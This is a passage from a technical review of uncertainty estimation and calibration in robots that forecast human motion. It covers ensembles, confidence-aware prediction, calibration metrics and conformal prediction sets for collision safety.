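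Singh tested one robot with one gait and trained no policies, so the effect of a wrong scale on policies remains unknown. The successful walking policies suggest that a good ranking can be enough to improve training, but a robot deciding how much space to leave around a person also needs the correct scale.

### When the models agree and are wrong

Suppose developers train five models on random resamples of the 500 doorway encounters in which the operator drove ahead. Each model's estimate of the probability that the person will yield would typically differ from 90% by little more than one percentage point. The models would disagree very little, although all five estimates would be about 40 points too high. More encounters of the same kind would reduce the disagreement further.

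An ensemble can also miss a change in how the world responds. Khan and Šiljak (*Nothing to Disagree About*, 2026) studied a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. Three models predicted the next scene from the last three camera frames, using image features from a pretrained vision network. Khan and Šiljak then changed the physics and measured three quantities, each as a multiple of its value in an otherwise identical trial with unchanged physics. One of these, "surprise", is the difference between the model's prediction and the frame that arrived.

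| Change | Error in block position | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, when it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the models became much less accurate but agreed more with each other. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal trials went off in only 2% of the slippery-floor trials. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

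The camera frames contained evidence of the slippery floor, but the models made little use of it. A separate classifier could partly distinguish slippery from normal trials using the same three frames. Replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion, hardly changed the models' errors. The models had been trained with only one level of friction, under which the block moved only while the agent pushed it, so using its motion would not have improved their predictions in training. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that a more varied ensemble would not help, because none of its members would use the relevant evidence.

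Their ensemble was small, only partly trained, and tested on a single simulated task, but the original developers' fully trained model also failed to account for the block's motion. The distinction between unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar responses applies to people as well. A patient who has tired since the morning may look the same to a camera but lean more heavily on the robot. The ensemble's models might still agree with each other as the patient's legs weaken, yet disagree more when the patient puts on a new dressing gown.

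Disagreement between models can also fail to reveal errors in long rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the recurrent state-space models behind the Dreamer agents on four simulated movement tasks. When a 50-step rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the gap between predicted and true body positions kept growing. The rollouts seemed to drift towards situations that were common in the training data. They also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. If a robot were helping a patient with an unusual gait to walk, a rollout could start from that gait and gradually drift towards a typical patient's, and the models would agree on the prediction.

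Khan and Šiljak did not find this drift, and disagreement in their rollouts kept rising. But its rank correlation with the true error fell from 0.56 at one step to 0.22 by step 15. This seems to conflict with Singh's correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. Singh pooled all the steps of each rollout, which raises the correlation because error and disagreement both tend to grow with time. In Khan and Šiljak's data, a count of steps ranked pooled errors as well as disagreement did, but in Singh's data disagreement ranked them clearly better. Pooling therefore explains only part of the difference. Singh's model also predicts joint angles and velocities directly, while the other two studies use features learned from images. Berger and colleagues argue that results for models that predict such physical quantities don't automatically carry over to models that use learned features. A robot that observes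 people through a camera is closer to the image-based studies, in which disagreement worked badly.

### Tying uncertainty to the horizon

Errors usually accumulate in a rollout, so a model should generally become less certain as it predicts further ahead. In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) build this into pretraining on videos without recorded actions. They argue that it makes no sense to train a model to predict a single future from such videos, because the unseen actions could lead to many. Their probabilistic ensemble predicts frames at random distances into the future, and an extra term in the training loss encourages its variance to grow with that distance. They then fine-tune the model for control and report that it significantly outperformed earlier methods on MetaWorld, the DeepMind Control Suite and RoboDesk, which are simulated benchmarks without people.

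The method addresses a weakness seen in Singh's tests, where the spread grew much too slowly with the horizon. But variance that grows can still be too small or too large. Success at control is only indirect evidence that the variance is the right size. A direct test would count how often outcomes fall within the stated range at each horizon.

Uncertainty about people doesn't always grow with time. Someone walking towards an exit may pass a pillar on either side, so their position in two seconds is uncertain, but in five seconds they will almost certainly be at the door. A loss that always favours growing variance could make the model too unsure that they will be there. The horizon also can't be used to identify unfamiliar people, because a two-second prediction looks equally far ahead for a steady walker and for someone on crutches.

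### Uncertainty about the person's pose

A robot's prediction can also be wrong because the robot has misjudged where the person's body is now. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) proposes combining KNOWN, which estimates body pose from an image, with PhysMoP, which predicts how the body will move next.

From an image $X$, KNOWN predicts a probability distribution over the person's pose and body shape, $Y$. It then splits the uncertainty about where the joints appear in the image, $p$, into two parts:

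$$\mathrm{Cov}[p\mid X]=\Sigma_p(X)+\mathrm{Cov}_Y\big[\Pi(J(Y),C)\big].$$

The first term, $\Sigma_p(X)$, is the network's estimate of observation noise, for example from a blurred image or a hidden arm. To calculate the second term, KNOWN samples many possible bodies $Y$, calculates their joint positions $J(Y)$, projects these into the image with the function $\Pi$ and the camera settings $C$, and measures how much the results vary. Zhang and Cui call this second term epistemic. It tends to be larger at the hands and feet, because a small error in a shoulder's angle also moves the elbow and the hand.

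The epistemic label is debatable because the second term comes from one network's predicted distribution, and Sale and colleagues argue that a single distribution can't represent epistemic uncertainty. Zhang and Cui acknowledge that its justification is empirical. The images with the highest values show steep camera angles, heavily hidden bodies and extreme poses, which are all rare in the training data. A camera mounted on a robot would often capture such views.

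The estimate identifies difficult images. After initial training, the average joint error was 58.1 millimetres over all test images and 81.3 on those with high epistemic uncertainty. The developers then trained KNOWN further, giving more weight to the images with the highest uncertainty. This reduced the errors to 55.9 and 70.3 millimetres, so the error on high-uncertainty images was still 26% above average. KNOWN takes 11.6 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough for a robot to use while moving.

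PhysMoP combines physics with patterns learned from recordings. Its physics branch uses the equation

$$M\ddot q+C=G,$$

where $\ddot q$ is the acceleration of the body's joint angles and position, $M$ represents inertia, $C$ covers gravity and the effects of rotation, and $G$ represents muscle and outside forces. (This $C$ is unrelated to the camera settings above.) A network estimates $M$, $C$ and $G$, and the model solves for the acceleration to calculate the next pose. A second branch predicts the whole movement directly from past poses, and another network decides how much weight to give each branch. On Human3.6M, a standard set of recorded movements, the average errors in millimetres were:

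| Method | 80 ms ahead | 400 ms ahead | 1 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| siMLPe, an earlier predictor | 9.6 | 57.3 | 109.4 |
| PhysMoP, physics branch | 2.1 | 42.2 | 148.2 |
| PhysMoP, learned branch | 4.4 | 47.8 | 103.3 |
| PhysMoP, combined | 2.1 | 43.8 | 103.9 |

The physics branch is very accurate at first, but its errors accumulate, and by one second it is the worst of the four. On a second dataset, 3DPW, PhysMoP reduced the error at 80 milliseconds from 12.1 to 0.7 millimetres.

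In all of these tests, PhysMoP received accurate motion-capture poses, whereas a robot would have to estimate poses from camera images. KNOWN's average error of 55.9 millimetres is over 25 times PhysMoP's error at 80 milliseconds, though the two are only roughly comparable because they align the bodies differently. Noise is especially harmful to the physics branch because that branch calculates acceleration from three successive poses. At 25 frames per second, independent errors of 10 millimetres in a hand's position in each frame produce an error of about 15 metres per second squared in its acceleration, which is more than the acceleration due to gravity.

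Zhang and Cui suggest three ways to use KNOWN's uncertainty. The system could sample many possible histories of the person's pose and run PhysMoP on each to get a range of forecasts instead of one. It could smooth the poses over time and give less weight to uncertain frames. When the pose is unfamiliar, it could switch from the physics branch to the learned one.

The proposal reports no new experiments, so the figures above come from separate tests of the two parts. Zhang and Cui outline a test on 3DPW videos that would include checking how often the true pose falls inside a 90% range. Neither part takes the robot's action as input, so even if the combination works, it will forecast how a person is about to move but not how that movement would change if the robot reached for their arm.

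### Doubt about the model of the person

A robot can also test its model of a person by comparing its predictions with what the person does. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) developed an early version of this idea for people walking near a small drone. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the mismatch between prediction and observation rose when the physics changed, while disagreement did not.

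Their model assumes that a person in state $x$ chooses action $u$ with probability

$$P(u\mid x;\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(x,u')}},$$

where $Q$ is the value of the action to the person. For someone walking to a known destination, $Q$ is higher for steps that shorten the route. Compare a one-metre step straight towards a distant goal with one straight away from it, which makes the total route two metres longer. With $\beta=0.05$, the step towards the goal is only 1.1 times as likely as the step away. With $\beta=10$, it is nearly 500 million times as likely.

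Cognitive scientists usually treat $\beta$ as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. Someone who walks around a coffee spill that the robot can't see is behaving sensibly, but the model doesn't explain their path, so $\beta$ should fall.

The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates them by Bayes' rule after every observation. Take a simpler case with two models and a person who can go only left or right. The confident model gives 0.95 to left and 0.05 to right, while the uninformed model gives 0.5 to each. The robot starts with 0.8 of its trust in the confident model, and the person goes right. The new trust in the confident model is

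$$\frac{0.8\times0.05}{0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.5}=\frac{0.04}{0.14}\approx0.29.$$

In the combined forecast, the probability that the next step will be to the left falls from 86% to 63%, so the robot has to allow for both directions. Another step to the right would reduce trust to 0.04. Trust recovers more slowly, because each step to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the confident model by only 1.9, while a step to the right divides them by ten. After one step to the right, trust takes four steps to the left to rise back above 0.8. Fisac and colleagues also gradually reduce the weight of older observations, so that one odd movement doesn't count against the model indefinitely. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that trials include conditions outside the training data and check whether unnecessary caution subsides once the uncertainty is resolved.

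Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. When people walked straight to a goal in the drone's model, adjusting $\beta$ made little difference. When they avoided a coffee spill missing from the model, the drone that adjusted $\beta$ generally kept further away from them and reached its own goal sooner than drones with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances from them, but the one that adjusted $\beta$ reached its goal several seconds sooner.

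The people in these recordings could not respond to the simulated drone, and the model assumes that people never do. If someone steps aside to let a real robot pass, the detour doesn't fit the model's predictions, so the model lowers $\beta$. The robot then becomes more cautious around a person who is cooperating with it.

### When no model fits

Bayes' rule only compares the robot's models with each other. In the example above, suppose the person does something to which the confident model gave 0.001 and the uninformed model 0.01. Both probabilities are 50 times lower than for the step to the right, but their ratio is the same, so trust in the confident model again falls to 0.29. The evidence that neither model fits is in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which drops from 0.14 to 0.0028. Normalising the probabilities discards this evidence unless the robot monitors the denominator separately.

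*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) criticizes methods that track uncertainty about what a person wants because they estimate only which of the listed goals is correct, not whether any of them is. The paper proposes that a robot also estimate how well its whole set of goals explains what the person does, and rely less on the person's input when the explanation is poor. It shows this on a robot arm that learns from demonstrations and from people pushing it.

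A low $\beta$ is a partial safeguard because it spreads the forecast over many directions. But it models the person as picking a new direction almost at random at every step. Many of those steps cancel out, so after ten steps the modeled person is typically only about three step-lengths from the start. A person walking straight to a door that isn't on the robot's list will be ten step-lengths away, and the model assigns almost no probability to that position, even though a low $\beta$ is meant to express uncertainty. This may partly explain why the drone with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 came closer to people avoiding the spill than the drone that adjusted $\beta$.

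Two later works question the exponential formula itself. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a system using the formula to infer what someone values can still rank policies correctly if $\beta$ is wrong, but that no other error in the formula is safe in general. That standard is stricter than a robot needs to predict a short walk. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that random noise around the best choice can't account for all the ways people depart from it. For instance, someone who drifts left while reading a phone makes the same error repeatedly, and changing $\beta$ can't represent a consistent drift.

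Confidence-aware prediction has since become much faster. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) estimates $\beta$ and the person's goal together, so that the robot can be confident about one destination and unsure about another. The method simulates 8,192 possible paths in parallel on a graphics processor, which takes about 8 milliseconds for one person. A robot using these predictions moved at up to 1.1 metres per second among people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, with up to five people in one experiment.

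At first, the forecasts for several people covered most of the free floor, and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues therefore excluded fast movement from the forecast for anyone the camera classified as stationary. This freed up space, but it also removes uncertainty just before a standing person starts walking. The researchers report an unspecified number of near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and people's behaviour. People also often changed course in response to the robot, which the model doesn't represent.

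*Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) takes a different approach to people who don't behave as the model predicts. Its planner searches for the robot actions that perform best under the worst human response within limits set by the designer, so it doesn't need a probability for each response. The designer has to choose those limits without knowing everything people might do, and the planner won't account for a stumble into the robot's path if the limits exclude it.

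## How are the uncertainty estimates calibrated?

In Singh's tests, the disagreement between models was generally larger where their errors were larger, but it was many times too small as an estimate of the size of those errors. Developers can find and correct this kind of fault by comparing a model's confidence with actual outcomes in cases it was not trained on. How they do this depends on whether the model outputs a probability, such as the chance that a person steps aside, or a region, such as the patch of floor where the person is predicted to be.

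### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram groups forecasts with similar probabilities into bins. For each bin, it plots the average forecast against how often the event happened, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b - \bar c_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ forecasts fall in bin $b$, $\bar c_b$ is their average, and $\bar y_b$ is the fraction of those events that happened. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, identifies 82 major metrics and lists seven weaknesses of this one.

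The corridor example, in which people step aside 70% of the time if the robot continues straight and 10% if it veers, shows how much the choice of metric matters. Three models have these scores (lower is better in every column):

| Forecast if the robot continues / veers | ECE | Brier score | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 / 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 / 0 | 0.15 | 0.175 | infinite |

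The first model, which is useless for choosing an action, has the same ECE as the second, which is ideal. The Brier score ranks the third model above the first because the third model's forecasts at least distinguish the two actions, but the total alone doesn't show that the third scores worse than the second because it is overconfident. The likelihood score, the average of $-\ln p$, is infinite for the third model because that model gave zero probability to something that happens in one encounter in ten when the robot veers. Lane warns that a single mislabelled recording can therefore ruin this score. Near people, such a severe penalty is partly an advantage, since a robot may take no precautions against a reaction with a forecast probability of zero.

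Expected calibration error (ECE) is especially poor at revealing errors in forecasts of rare harms. If a robot puts the chance of a patient falling at 0.1% and the true rate is 1%, falls are ten times as common as forecast, but the ECE is only 0.009. The Brier score is less than 1% worse than for a correct forecast, but the likelihood score is 25% worse.

Errors for different groups can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose a model predicts an 80% chance of stepping aside for each of 90 adults and 10 children, and 75 of the adults and 5 of the children do so. The reliability diagram looks perfect because 80 of the 100 people step aside, but the true rates are 83% for adults and 50% for children. Lane describes a variant that plots groups separately within each bin, but it requires the features that distinguish the groups.

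Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that developers should compare models only with proper scoring rules, such as the Brier and likelihood scores, whose expected value is best when the forecast equals the true probability. They consider calibration metrics useful only for diagnosing faults during development, because a simple correction can often repair a miscalibrated model. The table supports them. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 and every 0 with 0.1 turns the third model into the second, but no such correction can help the first, which gives the same output for both actions. Until someone makes the correction, though, a robot using the third model would act on 90% forecasts that are wrong 30% of the time.

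### Better ranking with worse confidence

Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation* that a change can improve a model's list of guesses while making its confidence much less reliable. They showed first-person kitchen videos to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that accepts images and text, and asked for ten ranked guesses at the person's next action. Because its answers varied between queries, they asked five times and combined the lists in several ways. One method, pairwise ranking, scores each action by how often it ranked above the others.

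On the first dataset, the right action was somewhere in the list for 42.5% of clips with a single query and 48.7% with pairwise ranking. But pairwise ranking raised the expected calibration error (ECE) for the top guess from 0.24 to 0.70, and that guess was right in only 15% of clips. On the second dataset, the share of clips with the right action in the list hardly changed, and the ECE rose from 0.25 to 0.64. A model's answers, like an ensemble's, can be consistent and still be wrong, and a simpler method that used the fraction of the five answers that agreed as the confidence had an ECE of about 0.60 on both datasets.

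Du and colleagues also report an ECE for the whole list, but it is hard to interpret. They define confidence in the list as the average of its ten probabilities. For pairwise ranking, these add up to at most 1, so the average can't exceed 0.1 even if the list nearly always contains the right action. On the first dataset, the reported error of 0.387 is exactly the gap between 0.487 and 0.1. The sum of the probabilities would have been a more natural measure of confidence.

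The study covers one small model and simulated decisions, so stronger models may have quite different error rates. It still gives a good reason to test confidence separately from ranking. If a robot used the pairwise scores and asked a person for confirmation only when its confidence was low, it would seldom ask, even though its top guess is usually wrong.

### Split conformal prediction

For a person's position, the robot usually needs a region of a suitable size. Split conformal prediction sets that size in five steps:

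1. Train the model and keep $n$ cases out of the training data as a calibration set.
2. Choose an error score, such as the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
3. Compute the score for every calibration case.
4. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the acceptable miss rate.
5. For a new case, include every outcome whose score would be no larger than the threshold.

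With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.6 metres, the robot draws a circle with a radius of 0.6 metres around each new prediction.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, and it falls inside the circle for 90 of those ranks. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that this is why the formula contains $n+1$. The argument doesn't require bell-shaped errors or a good model, though a bad model will produce very large circles.

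A fixed radius gives a steady walker the same margin as someone on crutches. Developers can instead divide each error by the model's uncertainty estimate before sorting. The model then determines which cases get wider regions, and the calibration data determine how wide the regions are overall. This suits a model like Singh's, whose uncertainty estimates rank cases correctly but are wrongly scaled.

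The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a robot has only one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the coverage from a single set follows a beta distribution. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation of the coverage is 3 percentage points, and there is a 6% chance that the true coverage is below 85%. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes that many cases as enough for most purposes.

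The method may not be adequate for preventing serious injuries. A target miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration cases. With fewer, $k$ exceeds $n$, so no recorded error can serve as the threshold and the method can only return the set of all possible outcomes. With exactly 999,999 cases, the threshold is the largest recorded error, and there is still a 14% chance that the true miss rate is more than twice the target.

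Data about people often violate exchangeability. Movements recorded from one person resemble each other more than they resemble another person's, and people may respond differently once the robot changes its behaviour. Weighted and adaptive versions of the method are designed to address this second problem. Zhang and Carlone (2025) accept that such data are not fully exchangeable. For *CUPS*, their method for estimating body pose and shape from video, they derive bounds on how much coverage could be lost.

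### Coverage of a joint or a whole movement

A coverage figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the prediction sets have to contain. Suppose a robot predicts the positions of 13 joints at 10 moments, and each of the 130 positions has its own set with 99% coverage. If misses were independent, all 130 sets would contain the true positions in only 27% of movements. Real misses tend to occur together, so the actual percentage would be higher, but it can't be calculated from the 99% coverage alone.

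The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable miss rate equally among the time steps. For 90% coverage of a movement with 25 time steps, each step needs 99.6% coverage. This works no matter how the errors at different steps are related, but it usually makes the regions too large.

*CRISP* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the whole movement together. It uses one region for all the joints at each time step, shaped by how errors at different joints were correlated in the past and by how the skeleton connects them. It chooses the thresholds for all the time steps jointly. On Human3.6M, with a target of 90%, the Bonferroni method's regions contained the complete movement 98.0% of the time and had an average normalised volume of 664. CRISP's regions contained it 90.3% of the time and had a volume of 183. An earlier method that did not use the skeleton had a volume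 of 195, so the skeleton probably accounts for little of the improvement.

Wei and colleagues took the calibration and test movements in Human3.6M from the same person. The result is good evidence that the method adds up joints and time steps correctly, but it doesn't show whether coverage holds for a new person.

Wei and colleagues also tested the regions as collision warnings, using recordings of two people working beside a robot arm. Using the regions instead of single predictions raised the share of collisions detected from 47% to 68%, but lowered the share of warnings that were correct from 82% to 65%. Missing about a third of the collisions is compatible with a target of 90% coverage, because they measured coverage on movements without collisions, and people may move differently just before one.

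### From camera images to dangerous failures per hour

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, try to turn prediction sets into the kind of figure that industrial safety standards require. Their system uses two cameras. A network finds the person's joints in each camera's image and estimates a covariance matrix for each joint, which describes the size and direction of the uncertainty. The system then combines the two views to calculate the joints' positions in three dimensions. A second network uses the last two seconds of poses to predict the next 0.4 seconds, with a covariance matrix $C$ for every joint and time step.

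The error score is the distance between the predicted position $\hat p$ and the actual position $p$, divided by the model's standard deviation in its most uncertain direction:

$$A = \frac{\lVert p - \hat p \rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(C)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $C$. Calibration gives a threshold $\alpha_k^j$ for each joint $j$ and time step $k$, and the prediction set is a sphere with radius $\alpha_k^j\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}$. If the standard deviation for a wrist is 3 centimetres and the threshold is 6 (invented figures), the radius is 18 centimetres. Spheres waste some space compared with ellipsoids, but a computer can check them for collisions faster.

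The spheres go to a safety filter called SARA shield. At each control step, it plans the robot's next small movement followed by a complete stop. The robot carries out this plan only if no part of the robot could reach any space the person might occupy before the stop. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed, which also ends in a stop.

The usual alternative follows the standard ISO 13855 and assumes that a person can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. Thumm and colleagues' sets had a median volume of 0.090 cubic metres, 7.6 times smaller than the 0.686 cubic metres of sets built on that assumption. However, their sets failed to contain a joint's true position 160 times in a million, above the target of 100, while the standard's sets failed 5 times in a million.

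To get from misses to a rate of dangerous failures, Thumm and colleagues define two events. A prediction failure, $F$, occurs when any joint leaves its sphere at any time step. A dangerous failure, $D$, occurs when the robot touches the person after the shield has approved the plan. Because $D$ can happen only if $F$ does, the expected number of dangerous failures per hour is

$$N_h \, P(F)\, P(D \mid F),$$

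where $N_h$ is the number of checks per hour. The shield checks every 4 milliseconds, so $N_h$ is 900,000.

They estimated $P(F)$ from recorded movements in Human3.6M. Successive test cases overlap almost completely, so the calculation treats them as a much smaller number of independent ones. To estimate $P(D \mid F)$, they took the 436 recorded prediction failures and replayed them in simulation at random positions and angles around a robot doing a pick-and-place task. Four of 265 billion placements led to a dangerous failure. At the chosen confidence level, four events are compatible with an expected number of up to about 21.5, which puts the limit on $P(D \mid F)$ at about $8.1 \times 10^{-11}$. With 0.013 for $P(F)$, the result is

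$$900{,}000 \times 0.013 \times 8.1\times10^{-11} \approx 9.5\times10^{-7}$$

dangerous failures per hour, with 99.999% confidence under the test conditions. This is just below the limit of one in a million for performance level d in ISO 13849-1, a level that collaborative robots commonly need.

The method doesn't require observing people for millions of hours, because the rarest part of the calculation comes from simulation. Thumm and colleagues also found strong evidence that calibration matters. When they skipped the conformal step and assumed that the network's covariances correctly described bell-shaped errors, 24,722 placements led to a dangerous failure. The limit rose to 0.016 dangerous failures per hour, or one every 62 hours.

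The final figure depends heavily on how much time people spend in the robot's path. In the simulation, a person is always within 10 metres of the robot but in its path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes would exceed the limit for level d, and half an hour would give about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The bound is also cautious because it uses the upper limit of 21.5 failures. Using the four observed failures gives roughly $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$. More simulated placements could narrow that gap.

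However, more placements would not add more people to the data. All the test movements come from one person, and the calibration data are half of another person's recordings. If the exchangeable units are people rather than short stretches of movement, calibrating on one person supports a guarantee of only 50%, because the calibration person and the test person are equally likely to have the larger error. Thumm and colleagues also removed movements faster than 2 metres per second, which would exclude many lunges and falls. And because they chose the placements independently of the movements, the simulated person never reaches for the robot or recoils from it.

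The system includes a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs, which might include the movements of unfamiliar people. Its thresholds allow it to reject about 10% of ordinary inputs, but removing the rejected inputs eliminated only 2 of the 436 prediction failures. The monitor did very well at separating human poses from images in a tiger-pose dataset, and real movements from sequences with shuffled frames, but these tasks are much easier than recognising an unusual gait.

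The motion network needs 50 consecutive poses, so rejecting 5% of frames would make 92% of its inputs unusable. Thumm and colleagues therefore replace a rejected pose with one the system predicted earlier. This reduced the share of unusable inputs from 16.6% to 12.6% and raised the average error by 1.9%. They acknowledge that the calibration doesn't cover reused predictions.

A stricter version of the system uses a single threshold for the whole movement instead of one for each joint and time step. It had no dangerous failures in the simulation, and its limit was $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. The median volume of its sets was 0.413 cubic metres, below the standard's, but the largest 5% were over 6.3 cubic metres, about twice the figure for the standard. A robot using it would probably stop more often when the model's uncertainty is high.

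Thumm and colleagues say that their figure is necessary but not sufficient for level d, which also has hardware and software requirements that their system doesn't meet. They ran the system on a real robot arm, and in every trial the arm stopped before the operator could reach it, but they don't report how many trials there were.

### Calibrating in the wrong space

*Uncertainty-aware calibrated 3D human motion forecasting with latent conformal prediction* (Ma, Li and Liang, 2026) calibrates in a latent space, where a network represents each movement as a set of learned numbers. Complicated movements can have a simpler distribution there, which makes it easier to fit a compact region around them. However, a prediction set has to describe the physical space in which collisions happen.

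According to Thumm and colleagues, that method's reported coverage for actual poses on Human3.6M is only 0.793, against a target of 0.95, so the true pose was outside the set about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

A robot has to predict which parts of the room a person's arm might occupy, so a region calibrated in latent space must be converted into a set of poses. An exactly invertible network could in principle do this without losing coverage, but any approximation in the conversion can leave out some of the poses. Distances in the latent space also need not correspond to distances in the room, so a small latent error could be a large error in the predicted position of the hand. Developers who calibrate in latent space therefore need to measure coverage again in metres. It is better to compute the conformal scores in physical space from the start.

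### What SPARC adds

Conformal calibration corrects the average size of the prediction sets but can't by itself detect an unfamiliar movement. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) combines it with an estimate of epistemic uncertainty that needs only one pass through a single network.

The last step of their network multiplies a vector of learned features $\phi$ by a set of weights to get the predicted positions. Hossain and colleagues keep the rest of the network fixed and treat these final weights as uncertain. Bayes' rule then gives an exact formula for how much the model's variance should grow:

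$$\kappa(x) = 1 + \phi(x)^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi(x), \qquad \Lambda = \lambda_0 I + \sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top,$$

where the sum covers the training examples, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda_0$ sets how tightly the weights are constrained before training. With a single feature that equals 1 in all of 100 training examples, and $\lambda_0 = 1$, $\Lambda$ is 101. A new case with the same feature value has $\kappa = 1.01$, so its variance hardly changes. If the value is 10, $\kappa$ is 1.99 and the variance almost doubles.

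SPARC multiplies a covariance matrix by $\kappa$, which widens the forecast without changing the correlations between errors at different joints and times. It then sets the final widths by split conformal prediction, using 512 calibration cases and a target coverage of 95%. These widths use a related version of $\kappa$ calculated for each joint.

Of the 18 methods compared, SPARC had the best likelihood score in all nine combinations of dataset and test procedure. It also had the best average rank for the width of its calibrated intervals, although a simpler model without uncertainty estimates predicted positions more accurately. On Human3.6M, the tenth of cases with the highest $\kappa$ had errors 1.79 times the average, so $\kappa$ identifies some of the difficult cases. Hossain and colleagues attribute SPARC's main gains to modelling how errors are related across joints and time.

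The 95% applies to each coordinate of each joint at each moment. A body with 20 joints and 25 time steps has 1,500 intervals, and an average of 75 may miss the true value. Hossain and colleagues drew the calibration and test cases at random from the same pool, so the two sets may include the same people and neighbouring moments of one movement. $\kappa$ also depends on the learned features. If the network gives a patient with weakening legs the same features as a healthy one, $\kappa$ will stay low, much as the ensemble's disagreement did on the slippery floor.

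### People missing from the calibration data

The fifteen activities in Human3.6M include walking a dog and taking a photograph, but not moving in a wheelchair. More recordings of the same kind would make the calibration more precise but provide no information about wheelchair users. Adding a few wheelchair users to the data doesn't solve the problem. If a calibration set contains one case each from 990 people on foot and 10 wheelchair users, and the target is 90%, the threshold is the 901st smallest error, and all ten wheelchair users could be among the 99 people with larger errors.

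Developers can instead calculate a separate threshold for each group, provided that cases within the group are exchangeable. With ten wheelchair users, the 90% threshold is the largest of the ten errors. This satisfies the guarantee on average, but there is an 11% chance that the true coverage for wheelchair users is below 80%. A 99% guarantee would need at least 99 wheelchair users, and Thumm and colleagues' target of 99.99% would need at least 9,999. An optional version of SPARC calculates separate thresholds for different levels of $\kappa$, so developers don't have to label people. It would help wheelchair users only if their $\kappa$ differed from other people's and the calibration data contained enough similar cases.

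Because average coverage can hide failures like this, *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* argues for measuring how far a method is from covering every kind of case. But coverage is hard to test in small groups. If the true coverage for wheelchair users is 70%, a test with ten of them still has a 15% chance of showing coverage of 90% or more.

Some problems would remain even with thousands of participants. A robot that uses separate thresholds has to recognise which one applies, and its camera may mistake a child for a distant adult. Falling back on the standard's assumed speed of 2 metres per second wouldn't reliably protect a child either, because many children can run faster. Even if Thumm and colleagues' spheres always contained all 13 joints of a wheelchair user, the robot could still hit the footrest, because the model predicts only the person's body.

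## What happens to calibration when the robot changes its behaviour?

Developers can make good calibration data obsolete by changing the robot's behaviour. If they let it drive faster or pass closer to people, it enters situations that were rare in the recordings, and people may act differently around it. This change in the data, caused by a change in the robot's policy, is called a policy-induced shift. The guarantee of conformal prediction no longer holds after such a shift, because the new encounters are not exchangeable with the recorded ones.

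### New situations, unchanged reactions

Suppose a robot's predictions of where a pedestrian will be are wrong by up to 0.2 metres when it moves slowly and by up to 1 metre when it moves fast, with every error in each range equally likely. In the calibration data, 90% of encounters are slow, so a margin of 0.20 metres (the radius of the prediction set) covers 90% of encounters. If developers then speed the robot up so that 90% of encounters are fast, the same margin covers only 27% of all encounters, and covering 90% again requires a margin of 0.89 metres.

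Neither the model nor the people have changed. The margin always covered only about 20% of the fast encounters, but these were too rare to affect the average.

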